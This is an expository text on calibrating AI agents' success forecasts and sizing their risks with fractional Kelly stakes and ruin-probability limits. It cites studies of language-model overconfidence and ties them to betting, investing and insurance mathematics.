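A model can greatly overestimate its chances of success when it chooses which unsolved problems to work on. In a November 2026 study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

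The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved only 10% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time. But its ranking score was 0.714, much better than the coding agents' scores. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. Its forecasts were reasonably useful for choosing which problems to try first, but they were much too high to use for deciding how much to bet on any of them.

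Selection probably contributed to the gap, since the list included only problems the model rated highly. Unfamiliarity probably contributed too, because no one had solved these problems before and promising approaches often turned out to be incomplete. The study cannot separate these effects from general overconfidence. That would have required forecasts for problems the model had not chosen and for comparable problems with known solutions.

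### Calibrated beliefs and calibrated actions

A good forecast protects the reserve only if the agent bases its decision on it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested this by asking twelve models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which nobody can predict reliably. The right choice was to decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable, but the models could also give a forecast or search the web.

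The models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking panel of real market indicators. Yet their stated probabilities hardly changed, averaging 4.7 points away from 50% without the panel and 7.7 points away with it. At even money, a stake calculated from those probabilities would have risen from about 9% of the reserve to about 15%, while the share of cases in which the models gave a forecast rose eightfold.

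In a separate test, Aggarwal replaced the numbers on the panel with invented ones. The models gave a forecast in 36.8% of cases, compared with 37.6% with the real panel and 24.5% with a shorter one. Most of the difference came from three of the twelve models, all made by Anthropic. Three others nearly always gave a forecast, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced unreadable output. Developers therefore have to test the particular model they use.

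The 54% figure counts any forecast as a decision to act, even one very close to 50%. Only 7.5% of the responses to the full panel were forecasts at least 15 points away from 50%. So the experiment is good evidence that irrelevant information can trigger action, but weaker evidence that it triggers large bets.

It also shows that comparing averages can miss a serious problem. With the full panel, the average forecast was 49.1% and prices rose in 50.6% of cases, so there was almost no bias on average. But prices rose only 35% of the time when the forecast chance of a rise was 55% to 65%, and 67% of the time when it was 35% to 45%. The calibration error was 0.079 with the forecasts grouped into five bands and 0.211 with ten, so a developer could have made the forecasts look good or bad by choosing the number of bands.

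*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between belief and action. Models could answer or skip exam questions, gaining one point for a correct answer and incurring a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models answered almost everything regardless of the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

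The researchers then applied the correct rule to the models' stated confidence. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this raised GPT-5 nano's score from −0.69 to almost zero and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. A model that skipped every question would have scored zero. The rule prevented most of the losses but could not make up for the models' overconfidence.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models required different levels of confidence before acting when the same decision was worded differently. An agent is therefore safer if it supplies only the probability and ordinary software calculates the stake. Asking first whether the outcome is knowable can also help. When Aggarwal told the models to decide this before choosing what to do, the share that gave a forecast fell from 54% to 10%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only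 to 48%.

### Keeping a record of forecasts and outcomes

To correct an agent's estimates, its developer needs a log of them. Before each action, the agent records the type of action, the chance of success, the expected gain and the expected loss. Afterwards, the outcome is recorded from a source other than the agent, such as an automated test or an invoice. The log might look like this after a few months.

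| Type of action | Number | Average forecast | Success rate | Bias | Plausible range for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting a test server | 400 | 97% | 97% | 0 points | 95% to 98% |
| Changing a live database | 40 | 95% | 85% | +10 points | 71% to 93% |
| Signing a supplier contract | 3 | 90% | 100% | −10 points | 44% to 100% |

If the developer combined all three types, the average forecast would be within about a point of the success rate, and the agent would seem almost perfectly calibrated. The 400 restarts would hide the agent's bias on databases, where mistakes do far more damage. That bias could be anything from 2 to 24 points. Three contracts are too few to estimate the agent's bias on contracts with any precision.

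An agent needs an especially long record to show that a disaster is rare. The earlier action, which would gain 1% of the reserve or lose 60%, is acceptable only if its chance of failure is below 1.1%. The agent would need about 270 successes in a row before its record alone could rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Few agents will sign that many contracts, so the developer has to reduce the possible loss instead.

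To estimate random error in costs and losses, the developer can calculate the standard deviation of the differences between the estimates and the actual amounts. Probabilities need a different method, because a success or failure does not show what the probability was. The developer can ask the agent for the same forecast several times, with the information in a different order each time. The variation between the answers gives a minimum for the random error, since it leaves out any mistake the agent makes every time. The developer then uses the measured bias and random error to determine how far to shrink the stake.

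The log should also include the options that the agent considered and rejected. If it contains only the chosen actions, the measured bias includes the effect of selection and holds only while the agent chooses from a similar number of options. An agent that used to compare three suppliers and now compares fifty will overestimate the one it picks by more than its measured bias.

An action is unfamiliar if it involves a new tool, a new kind of contract or a much larger sum than before, and a new version of the model makes every action somewhat unfamiliar. The developer should assess unfamiliar actions separately, starting from the agent's success rate on other tasks that were new to it rather than its success rate on routine work. If there are too few of those tasks to give a useful rate, the developer should assume that the agent's forecast is worth very little.

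## Shrinking the stake for estimation error

Correcting an agent's estimates for bias still leaves random error, which alone is a reason to stake less than the Kelly formula gives. How much less depends on how large the error is compared with the edge.

### The best fraction of the Kelly stake

Let m be the true edge of a bet and M the agent's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is unbiased, so that over many estimates of the same edge M averages m, and suppose its error has variance t², so that t is its standard error. The agent stakes k times the Kelly stake that its estimate implies. On an even-money bet with a small edge, the variance of the outcome is close to 1 and the estimated Kelly stake is simply M, so the agent stakes kM. The approximate growth formula, edge × f − variance × f²/2, then gives

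growth = k m M − k² M²/2

M averages m, but M² averages m² + t², because a squared error is positive whichever way the error goes. Expected growth is therefore

k m² − k²(m² + t²)/2

The derivative with respect to k is m² − k(m² + t²), which is zero at

k = m²/(m² + t²)

If the bet has some other variance, the whole expression shrinks or grows in proportion and the best k stays the same.

The table gives growth as a share of what an agent that knew the edge would achieve.

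| Standard error of the estimated edge | Best fraction of the Kelly stake | Growth at the best fraction | Growth at half Kelly | Growth at full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Half the edge | 80% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Equal to the edge | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Twice the edge | 20% | 20% | −25% | −300% |

When the error is as large as the edge, half Kelly is best and full Kelly produces no growth. An error that large is easy to make. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the edge is 20 points, and an error of ten points in the probability is an error of 20 points in the edge. After 24 flips, an agent's estimate of the probability would have a standard error of about ten points, and the agent should stake half the Kelly amount. After 96 flips, the standard error would be five points, and the agent should stake 80% of the Kelly amount.

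The exact growth formula gives nearly the same answer. In the last section, an agent estimated this coin at 50% in half the rounds and 70% in the others, and it made no money with full Kelly stakes. With half Kelly, it would stake nothing in the 50% rounds and 20% of its reserve in the 70% rounds. Its reserve would grow by about 1% a round, half of what it could earn if it knew the odds.

### Why overestimates cost more

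Under the approximate formula, staking too much and staking too little by the same amount reduce growth equally. Scaling every stake down still helps because it reduces the stakes that are too large by more than those that are too small. In the coin example, halving cuts the excessive stake by 20 points and leaves the stake of zero unchanged.

A second reason to shrink the stake is that the exact growth curve falls more steeply when the agent bets too much than when it bets too little. An agent that badly overestimates a bet can lose almost its whole reserve, which is worse than the growth it would forgo by underestimating the bet and declining it.

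The earlier action, which gains a tenth of what it risks and succeeds 95% of the time, has a Kelly stake of 45% of the reserve. At that stake, the reserve grows by about 1.2% a round. An agent that puts the chance of success at 91% stakes 1%, and its reserve barely grows. An agent that puts it at 99% stakes 89%, and its reserve shrinks by about 2.9% a round. Both estimates are off by four points, but the overestimate reduces growth by more than three times as much. An agent that makes each mistake half the time is right on average, yet its reserve shrinks by about 1.4% a round. If it halved its stakes, the reserve would grow by about 0.6% a round.

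The derivation assumed that an agent with a negative estimate bets on the other side. A gambler can often do that, but an agent deciding whether to run a database migration can only proceed or decline. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) works out the growth of a full Kelly bettor who declines whenever the estimated edge is negative, with normally distributed errors. When the error equals the edge, this bettor gets 24% of the maximum growth, compared with zero for one that bets on the other side. Growth reaches zero when the error is about 1.2 times the edge. In the same calculation, the best fraction is 56% when error and edge are equal, so the option of declining makes only a small difference to how far the agent should shrink its stake.

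The paper also reports that it was hard to improve on full Kelly in this setting by allowing for the typical error. If the edge is known to be about as large as the error, betting 56% of the Kelly stake raises growth from 24% to 61% of the maximum. But a bettor who uses that fraction every time loses growth on bets where the edge is much larger than the error, and doesn't know in advance which bets those are.

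### The edge is unknown too

The best fraction depends on m, which the agent is trying to estimate. The easiest approach is to use the estimate M instead. *Never Go Full Kelly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends a rule of this kind, 1 − 1/(1 + SR²), where SR is the edge divided by its standard deviation.

This rule shrinks the stake too little because M² is larger than m² on average, which overstates the edge. The mistake is worst when the agent has overestimated by chance, since higher estimates are shrunk less. Suppose the true edge and the standard error are both ten points, so the Kelly stake is 10% of the reserve. If the agent estimates 20 points, the rule sets the fraction at 80% and the agent stakes 16%. If it estimates five points, it stakes 1%.

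Subtracting t² from M² removes the average error, which gives a fraction of 1 − t²/M². The agent then stakes nothing unless its estimate is larger than the standard error. But an estimate of 20 points still leads to a stake of 15%, because one estimate isn't enough to determine whether it is high by luck.

A log of past actions shows how large the edges of similar actions usually are. The developer can then replace m² with the average squared edge for actions of the same type and use one fraction for all of them.

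Shrinking the stake does not replace the correction for bias. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 15 points on the harder terminal benchmark, and half Kelly would cut its even-money stake from 54% of the reserve to 27%, which is close to the correct 25% only by luck. Gemini 3 Pro made much the same forecast on its own tasks but succeeded so much less often that any stake above zero would have been too large. Half Kelly would still shrink its reserve by about 18% a round.

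### Evidence from betting and investing

The standard treatment is Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013). It averages the exact growth formula over the possible estimates and looks for the fraction that gives the highest result. Morse's *Fractional Kelly* reproduces the paper's main example, an even-money bet with a true winning chance of 70%. The best fraction is about a half when the standard error of the estimated probability is 20 points, and close to one when it is five points. The approximate formula gives 50% and 94%, respectively.

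In this example, however, the approximation overstates full Kelly's growth. It predicts zero growth with the 20-point error, but under the exact formula the reserve shrinks by about 5% a round. Baker and McHale also prove that, for a bettor who can take either side, some shrinkage is best whatever the shape of the error distribution. The shrunken stakes did better than full Kelly in their simulations and on tennis betting data.

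Investors face the same problem when they estimate a stock's average return from its past prices. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) shows that investing a fraction of the Kelly amount is identical to investing the full Kelly amount calculated from shrunken estimates, where each estimated return is pulled toward the interest rate on cash. Statisticians can choose how far to shrink an estimate by minimising its expected squared error, so this method can also set the fraction of Kelly to invest. For a single stock, it again gives m²/(m² + t²).

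The best fraction can be low even with years of data. If a stock beats cash by 5% a year on average, with a yearly standard deviation of 20%, the standard error of that average after 12 years is 5.8%, which is more than the average. The best fraction is then 43%.

Rising and Wyner tested the idea on simulated returns based on S&P 500 stocks that had traded continuously under the same ticker symbol from 1999 to 2010. In each of 1,000 trials, they picked 25 stocks at random and built two portfolios, one using shrunken average returns with estimated variances and correlations, and the other using unshrunken average returns with the true variances and correlations. The first lost far less growth, even though the second used better information about risk. Rising and Wyner conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds in practice mainly because it reduces estimation error. The simulation supports this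 conclusion because they scored the portfolios only on growth and gave no credit for lower volatility.

Results from horse racing are less favourable to halving every bet. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) used 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse from 2002 to 2016, randomly split into five sets of 1,200. A statistical model estimated each horse's chance of winning from its record, its jockey, the market odds and other factors. Each simulated bettor started with 500, and the table gives averages over the five sets.

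| Method | Final wealth | Races bet on | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Kelly | 743 | 493 | 5.39 |
| Full Kelly | 1,039 | 493 | 12.60 |
| Full Kelly on probabilities averaged over the model's uncertainty | 1,044 | 502 | 12.90 |
| Robust method, strictest version | 1,244 | 250 | 21.08 |

The robust method chooses bets to maximize the growth that the bettor can be 99% sure of achieving, given the uncertainty in the model. It wagered 15% less in total than full Kelly but made larger bets on about half as many races. So it dealt with uncertainty mostly by declining doubtful bets, whereas half Kelly halved every bet.

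Half Kelly finished well behind full Kelly, as the formula predicts when the estimates are accurate. But Metel appears to have fitted the model and simulated the bets on the same races, which would make the estimates look more accurate than they would be on new races. Metel also tried three settings, of which the strictest did best. The study is better evidence for declining doubtful bets than for staking full Kelly on the rest.

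An agent often can't choose the size of an action, so it can't scale down to a fraction of the Kelly stake. Instead, it has to correct its probability and run the yes-or-no test again. In the log from the last section, the agent forecast a 95% chance of success for changes to a live database but succeeded 85% of the time. If success gains a tenth of what failure destroys, the chance of success must be above 91%, so the action passes the test at 95% but fails at the corrected 85%.

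*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) describes estimation error in Kelly investing as an open problem. In one of its examples, a stock rises or falls by a factor of 1.5 with equal chance each period, while a bond pays 5%. A Kelly investor who knows the factor puts 20% of their money in the stock. One who believes the factor is 3 puts in 46%, and their money grows more slowly than if they had held only the bond.

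Their remedy is to mix two Kelly portfolios, one of which includes options, contracts whose value depends on the stock's later price. When the investor has misjudged the stock, one portfolio does better than planned where the other does worse, and in their simple model the right mixture protects against the error in the long run. An agent could do something similar by buying insurance or negotiating a refund clause, but it can't buy an option on whether a backup will work.

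Other statistical criteria also lead to fractional Kelly. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes earlier work on two estimates of the Kelly portfolio, one that is unbiased and one that loses the least growth on average. Both are fractions of the portfolio an investor would get by treating the estimated returns as true.

### When half Kelly is the most an agent should stake

Half Kelly is popular with gamblers, and Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives it from a limit on how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Li considers many trading strategies whose true edges vary around zero with variance s². If estimates of these edges have error variance t², the best fraction is

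s²/(s² + t²)

This is the earlier formula with the average squared edge in place of m².

Li then asks how large the fraction can be for a model fitted to data. Fitting d adjustable numbers to n independent observations leaves an error variance of at least d/n. Markets are hard to predict, so the edges can't be large either. If ρ is the highest ratio of edge to volatility that any strategy could achieve in one period, then s² is at most ρ². Together these limits give

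best fraction ≤ 1/(1 + d/(ρ²n))

Suppose ρ is 0.05 a day and the investor has ten years of data, or 2,500 trading days, so that ρ²n is 6.25. A model with one adjustable number could justify a stake of up to 86% of Kelly. The limit falls to 51% with six adjustable numbers and 24% with twenty.

Li treats ρ²n as a budget for a model's adjustable numbers, because a model with more than that would on average predict no better than assuming there is no edge. An investor whose model uses the whole budget should stake at most half Kelly, and full Kelly would then have zero or negative expected growth. Li stresses that the best model would use less than the full budget. Li also suggests that investors' habit of staking about half Kelly is evidence that they come close to using the whole budget, but this evidence is weak because many choose half Kelly for its smaller swings.

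An agent can raise its fraction by reducing its error, and Li recommends averaging several versions of the same model. With a language model, an agent can instead ask for the same forecast several times and average the answers. This reduces only the error that differs between answers. Suppose the standard error equals the edge, so that the best fraction is 50%, and 60% of the error variance comes from variation between answers. Averaging five answers would remove about half of the total variance and raise the best fraction to 66%. More answers could not raise it above 71%.

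### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian describes uncertainty about a bet's chance of winning with a probability distribution over the possible chances, and updates it with evidence to get a posterior distribution. A Bayesian who wants to maximise expected logarithmic growth has no reason to stake less just because the posterior is wide.

For any stake f, the growth rate, p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), is linear in p. Averaging it over the posterior therefore replaces p with the posterior mean, so the best stake is the Kelly stake for that mean, however uncertain the agent is about p.

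Suppose one agent is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and another thinks the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. Both give the next flip a 60% chance of heads, so each should stake 20% of its bankroll. In logarithmic terms, the second agent loses about 2% a round if the coin is fair and gains about 6.1% a round if it lands heads 70% of the time. The average is a gain of about 2%, the same as for the first agent.

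Chu, Wu and Swartz, in *Modified Kelly Fraction*, reach the same conclusion for sports betting. They measure a stake's loss as the growth it gives up relative to the true Kelly stake, and show that full Kelly on the posterior mean minimizes the expected loss. In their example, a gambler has won 100 of 180 bets, with each win paying 0.909 times the stake. Using that 55.6% win rate as the chance of winning gives a Kelly stake of 6.7% of the bankroll.

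The gambler's prior, though, was centred on 50%, with the weight of 100 bets, 50 of them won. Combining this prior with the record gives a win probability of (100 + 50)/(180 + 100), or 53.6%. This reduces the Kelly stake to 2.5%, which is 37% of the original. The gambler still stakes full Kelly, but the bet is much smaller because the prior has shrunk the estimate.

This result depends on scoring a stake by the growth it loses. Chu and colleagues point out that other scores, such as the distance between the chosen stake and the true Kelly stake, can give markedly different fractions.

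The shrinkage decreases as evidence accumulates. If the same gambler went on to win 1,000 of 1,800 bets, the posterior mean would be 55.3%, and the stake would be 91% of the one calculated from the raw win rate. In *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion* (2016, first printed in 1996), Browne and Whitt derive the best policies for gamblers and investors who have logarithmic utility and don't know the true parameters. A logarithmic bettor can recalculate the posterior mean after each result and stake full Kelly on it, without allowing for what they might learn from later results. This is an instance of Ferguson's result that a bettor with logarithmic utility can treat each bet separately.

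### The dispute under *Never Go Full Kelly*

These two arguments were debated in the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*. The post used Baker and McHale's model to argue that full Kelly is too much whenever the bettor is uncertain about the probability. A commenter, Abram, did not see how this followed. Abram argued that if a bettor has logarithmic utility and their best estimate of the probability is p, the Kelly stake for p maximises their expected utility, because p already accounts for any doubt about the model.

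Abram put the objection as an imaginary conversation between a Bayesian and a critic who keeps looking for the flaw in full Kelly. If the Bayesian's probabilities might be poorly calibrated, the Bayesian can check past forecasts and adjust. If the world might suddenly change, the Bayesian should include that possibility in the forecast. Each doubt is a reason to change p, and full Kelly on the new p is still best.

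The poster replied that the two of them were calculating different averages. The poster held the true probability fixed, let the estimate vary, and worked out how a bettor who trusts each estimate would do, which favours a stake below full Kelly. Abram took the estimate as given and used it to weigh winning against losing, which favours full Kelly.

Abram accepted the distinction but thought only the second calculation could guide a decision, because the first assumes a true probability that the bettor cannot see. Abram called this a "God's-eye view" and compared the disagreement to an old argument in statistics over whether an estimator should be right on average for each possible truth or have the smallest expected error given the statistician's beliefs. Abram thought the Bayesians, who take the second position, had won that argument.

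The poster replied that the bettor's probabilities were calibrated all along, but that being calibrated is different from being right. A person who forecasts 50% for every sports match can be perfectly calibrated and still should not bet against someone who knows more. Abram answered that this conceded the main point. If events forecast at 60% happen 60% of the time, full Kelly on the forecasts gives the best long-run growth, unless the bettor has further information. Abram thought the sports forecaster should decline the bet because the other side knows more, which is a separate argument. Abram agreed that full Kelly seemed too high in practice and objected only to this argument against it.

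Abram was right about calibrated estimates, but the formula m²/(m² + t²) applies to unbiased estimates, which are usually not calibrated. Suppose the true edges of an agent's possible actions vary around zero with a standard deviation of ten points, and the agent's estimates have a standard error of ten points. Repeated estimates of any one action would average its true edge, so the estimates are unbiased. But among the actions the agent estimates at 20 points, the true edge averages only ten, because more of these estimates are too high by chance than too low. An agent that stakes full Kelly on its raw estimates stakes twice as much as it should on each of these actions.

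The Bayesian halves the estimate and stakes full Kelly on the result, while the poster keeps the estimate and stakes half Kelly, so both stake 10% of the reserve. Averaging the first calculation over all possible true edges gives the same s²/(s² + t²) that appears in the Bayesian's corrected estimate.

The two methods differ when similar actions usually have a positive edge. Bayesian adjustment then raises a low estimate toward the usual value, while fractional Kelly lowers every stake. If an agent's routine server restarts have succeeded 97% of the time and the agent gives the next one a 90% chance of success for no particular reason, the true chance is probably higher than 90%.

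### Shrinking only once

Since the Bayesian correction and the fractional stake are the same adjustment, an agent should make it only once. Li warns that a forecasting model may already shrink its estimates, in which case cutting the stake for the same uncertainty counts it twice. In Chu and colleagues' example, a gambler who halved the 2.5% stake would bet less than a fifth of the stake calculated from the raw record.

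An agent and its developer can easily correct for the same error more than once. The model might lower its forecast to be safe, the developer might rescale the forecast against the log, and the software that sets the stake might apply half Kelly. If the first correction was right and each of the other two halved the stake, the agent would stake a quarter of the best amount and get about 44% of the available growth.

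Shrinking twice is a much smaller mistake than not shrinking at all. Half Kelly on an estimate that was already correct gives up a quarter of the attainable growth, whereas full Kelly on a raw estimate gives up all of it when the error equals the edge. If the error is larger than the edge, the reserve declines. A developer who can't tell whether an agent's estimates have been shrunk should therefore assume they haven't.

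With a long enough log, the developer can check whether the estimates are already shrunk by grouping past actions by estimated edge and comparing each group's estimate with its average result. If actions estimated at 20 points earned about 20 points on average, the estimates are already shrunk. If they earned about ten, the best fraction is a half. For even-money bets, a group needs about 400 actions to bring the standard error of its average edge down to five points.

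In a betting market, the odds provide a prior. If p is the bettor's own estimate of the chance of winning and q is the chance at which the bet breaks even, the Kelly stake is (p − q)/(1 − q). Morse shows that moving the estimate part of the way from p to q reduces the stake in the same proportion. A bettor who thinks the market knows as much as they do should weight p and q equally, which amounts to half Kelly. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives this as a second, separate reason to stake less, and Abram noted that the reduced stake is full Kelly on the updated probability.

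The post quotes the blogger Zvi, who would settle on about 80% when a forecasting model gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning and a market gives 62%. Using 80% instead of 90% lowers the Kelly stake at the market's odds from 74% of the bettor's wealth to 47%, which is still a lot to bet on one election.

An agent negotiating a contract can apply the same reasoning to the other party. A supplier that offers a large discount for paying three years in advance may know something about its own finances that the agent does not.

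### Reasons to stake even less

The Bayesian argument requires the right prior, and an overconfident prior does more harm than an overly cautious one. Suppose the true edges of an agent's actions have a standard deviation of five points and its estimates have a standard error of ten. The best stake is then 20% of Kelly. If the agent overestimates the standard deviation of the edges by a factor of two, at ten points, it will stake 50% of Kelly and its reserve will shrink. If it underestimates it by the same factor, at 2.5 points, it will stake about 6% of Kelly and still get half of the available growth. An agent that is unsure of its prior should therefore lean toward a narrower one.

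The model behind the estimates can also be wrong in ways that past data do not reveal. Li therefore reduces the estimated edge before applying the fraction. The deduction depends on how much a strategy's results have varied between past periods, with a minimum that the investor sets in advance in case the record looks unusually steady. Li also deducts trading costs and an allowance for the edge fading over time. An agent's edge could fade similarly, for example after a supplier changes its refund terms.

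An agent that uses raw estimates to choose among several options should shrink its stake further, because the highest estimate tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse). Li subtracts √(2 ln N) standard errors from the estimate of a strategy chosen from N candidates. With ten candidates this is 2.1 standard errors, more than the average overestimate of 1.54 standard errors when all ten are worthless. A Bayesian agent with the right prior doesn't need this deduction, but it protects an agent whose prior is too wide, which is also the agent that selection hurts most.

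The principal may be more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies. Li finds that this doesn't change the best correction for estimation error, so the two reductions multiply. If estimation error and the principal's risk aversion would each justify half Kelly on their own, the agent should stake a quarter of the Kelly amount calculated from its raw estimate.

For such a principal, uncertainty about the odds matters in its own right when one mistaken belief affects many bets. Suppose the agent that thought a coin's chance of heads was either 50% or 70% stakes 20% of its reserve on each of 100 flips without revising its belief. The reserve typically grows about 430-fold if the chance is 70%, but falls to 13% of its starting value if the coin is fair. A logarithmic bettor accepts this because the average growth rate is good, but many principals would refuse an even chance of losing most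 of what they have. Revising the belief after each flip would reduce the danger, although an agent that makes a few large, irreversible commitments may have little chance to learn before it suffers the losses.

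## Capping the chance of ruin

A stake that maximises growth can still leave a large chance of losing most of the reserve along the way. To limit that chance, a principal can set the highest probability of such a loss they will accept, then calculate the largest stake that stays within it.

### Fixed stakes

Suppose an agent bets the same sum on every flip of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and its reserve is N times that sum. Let r be the chance that the agent ever falls one stake below where it started. It can do this by losing the next flip, with probability q, or by winning it, with probability p, and later falling two stakes. Falling two stakes means falling one stake twice, so

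r = q + p r²

The solutions are 1 and q/p, and q/p is the right one when the bet is favourable. To lose its whole reserve, the agent has to fall one stake N times over, which gives the classic gambler's ruin formula:

chance of ruin = (q/p)^N

For this coin, q/p is two thirds. An agent that always bets a fifth of its starting reserve has a 13% chance of ever going broke. The chance is 1.7% if it bets a tenth and 0.03% if it bets a twentieth. To keep the chance below 1%, the agent needs a reserve of at least 12 stakes, so it can bet at most 8.3% of its starting reserve.

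Insurers have the same problem, but their losses vary in size. In the Cramér-Lundberg model, which *On ruin probabilities in the presence of risky investments and random switching* (2023) traces back to 1903, an insurer collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. By Lundberg's inequality, the chance of ruin with a reserve of u is at most e^(−Ru), where R is the positive number that makes the average of e^(−R × gain) equal to 1. The gain is the premium collected between two claims minus the second claim. For the coin, this condition gives R = ln(p/q) per stake, and putting that into the bound gives the gambler's formula again.

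Suppose an agent earns $1,200 a month and makes about one mistake a month, costing $1,000 on average. If the costs follow an exponential distribution, with many small mistakes and a few large ones, the chance of ruin is 16% with a reserve of $10,000, 3% with $20,000 and 0.6% with $30,000. Each extra $10,000 in reserve divides the chance by about five.

A larger reserve helps much less when enormous losses are more common than this. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (Sakuma and Tashiro, 2026) gives the formula for heavy-tailed losses, where a single huge loss usually causes ruin. If the chance of a loss above a given size falls with the square of that size, doubling a large reserve only halves the chance of ruin. An agent that mostly makes $50 mistakes but could delete the company's database is closer to the heavy-tailed case.

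The reserve itself also has to be safe. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) considers an insurer that keeps its reserve in an asset with average growth a and volatility σ. Ruin is certain for any starting reserve if 2a/σ² is 1 or less, for example if the asset grows by 5% a year with a volatility of 32%. The Kelly stake in such an asset is a fraction a/σ² of the reserve, so ruin is certain when the whole reserve is at least twice the Kelly stake.

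### Proportional stakes

An agent that stakes a fixed fraction of its current reserve never reaches zero, but it can lose so much that its principal has to give up. The useful measure of ruin is therefore the chance that the reserve ever falls to a fraction x of its starting level.

Lundberg's method gives the answer when applied to the logarithm of the reserve. If gains and losses are small and frequent, R is twice the average gain divided by the variance. At c times the Kelly stake, the logarithm gains c(2 − c) × edge²/(2 × variance) per round on average, and its own variance is c² × edge²/variance. The edge and the variance of the bet cancel out, leaving R = 2/c − 1. Falling to a share x of the start means that the logarithm drops by ln(1/x), so

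chance of ever falling to x = x^(2/c − 1)

| Stake | Chance of ever falling to half | To a quarter | To a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.00001% |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Full Kelly | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| One and a half times Kelly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Double Kelly | Certain | Certain | Certain |

*Why fractional Kelly?* (2023) reports that a bettor staking the full Kelly amount has an X% chance of falling to X% of the starting bankroll. Halving the stake reduces growth by only a quarter, but it cuts the chance of losing half the bankroll from 50% to 12.5% and the chance of losing 90% from 10% to 0.1%.

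To find the stake for a tolerated chance β of ever falling to x, solve the formula for c:

c = 2/(1 + ln β/ln x)

A principal who will accept a 1% chance of ever losing half the reserve should therefore have the agent stake about 26% of Kelly.

These figures measure the fall from the starting level. Falls from the highest level reached so far are worse, because a growing reserve keeps setting new highs to fall from. In *Probability distribution of drawdowns in risky investments*, Maslov and Zhang measure such a fall by how many times smaller the reserve has become. They find that these falls follow a power law, and that the average fall is on the verge of becoming infinite at full Kelly. In the long run, a full Kelly bettor spends half the time below half their previous peak. A principal who compares an agent's current reserve with its peak will therefore often think the agent is failing.

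*Optimal Betting* limits the variance of log growth instead. For a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, one setting of its penalty on variance lowers the stake from 50% of the reserve to 20%. Growth falls from 13% to 8% a round, and the variance falls by nearly 90%. The variance is easier to calculate for complicated bets, but it means little to most principals. In this example, the 20% stake carries about a 5% chance of ever losing half the reserve.

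### When the edge is smaller than the agent thinks

The drawdown formula depends on the true Kelly stake. If an agent intends to stake half Kelly but its true edge is half what it believes, it is actually staking full Kelly, and its chance of losing half the reserve is 50% instead of 12.5%.

| Intended stake | Chance of halving if the estimate is right | If the true edge is half the estimate | If it is a quarter |
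|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 0.8% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | 50% | Certain |
| Full Kelly | 50% | Certain | Certain |

Even when an agent's estimate is right on average, its chance of ruin can be much higher than it calculates. Suppose the true edge is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below the estimate. At half Kelly, the chance of halving is 3% if the edge is higher and 50% if it is lower, an average of 27%. At quarter Kelly, the average is 6%, eight times the 0.8% that the agent would calculate from its average estimate. The Bayesian in the last section needed only the average of the possible odds to maximise log growth, but an agent capping its chance of ruin also needs to know how widely the possibilities are spread, at least if it does not revise its estimate as it goes.

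If the edge might be negative, no reserve is large enough. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that it lands heads less than half the time. With fixed stakes and no revision, ruin is certain in the bad case. The overall chance of ruin is then

0.9 × (2/3)^N + 0.1

The chance of ruin is 11.6% with a reserve of 10 stakes and 10.03% with 20, and it never falls below 10%. Proportional stakes have the same minimum, because a bettor with a negative edge will eventually fall to any given share of the starting reserve.

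*Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks* (Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel, 2011) shows that as an insurer's reserve grows, its chance of ruin falls toward a floor, which is the chance that claims cost more on average than premiums bring in. In the earlier example, if there is a 10% chance that the true average cost of the agent's monthly mistakes is more than $1,200, saving cannot bring the company's chance of ruin below 10%. Even getting close to the floor can take a very large reserve, since in one of the paper's examples the gap shrinks only in proportion to one over the reserve.

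The floor disappears if the business is profitable under every plausible assumption. Sakuma and Tashiro show that, with light-tailed losses, the chance of ruin then falls exponentially again, but the worst plausible rate of losses determines how fast. A developer setting aside a large reserve should therefore base it on the worst rate of accidents they consider plausible, even if they think that rate is unlikely.

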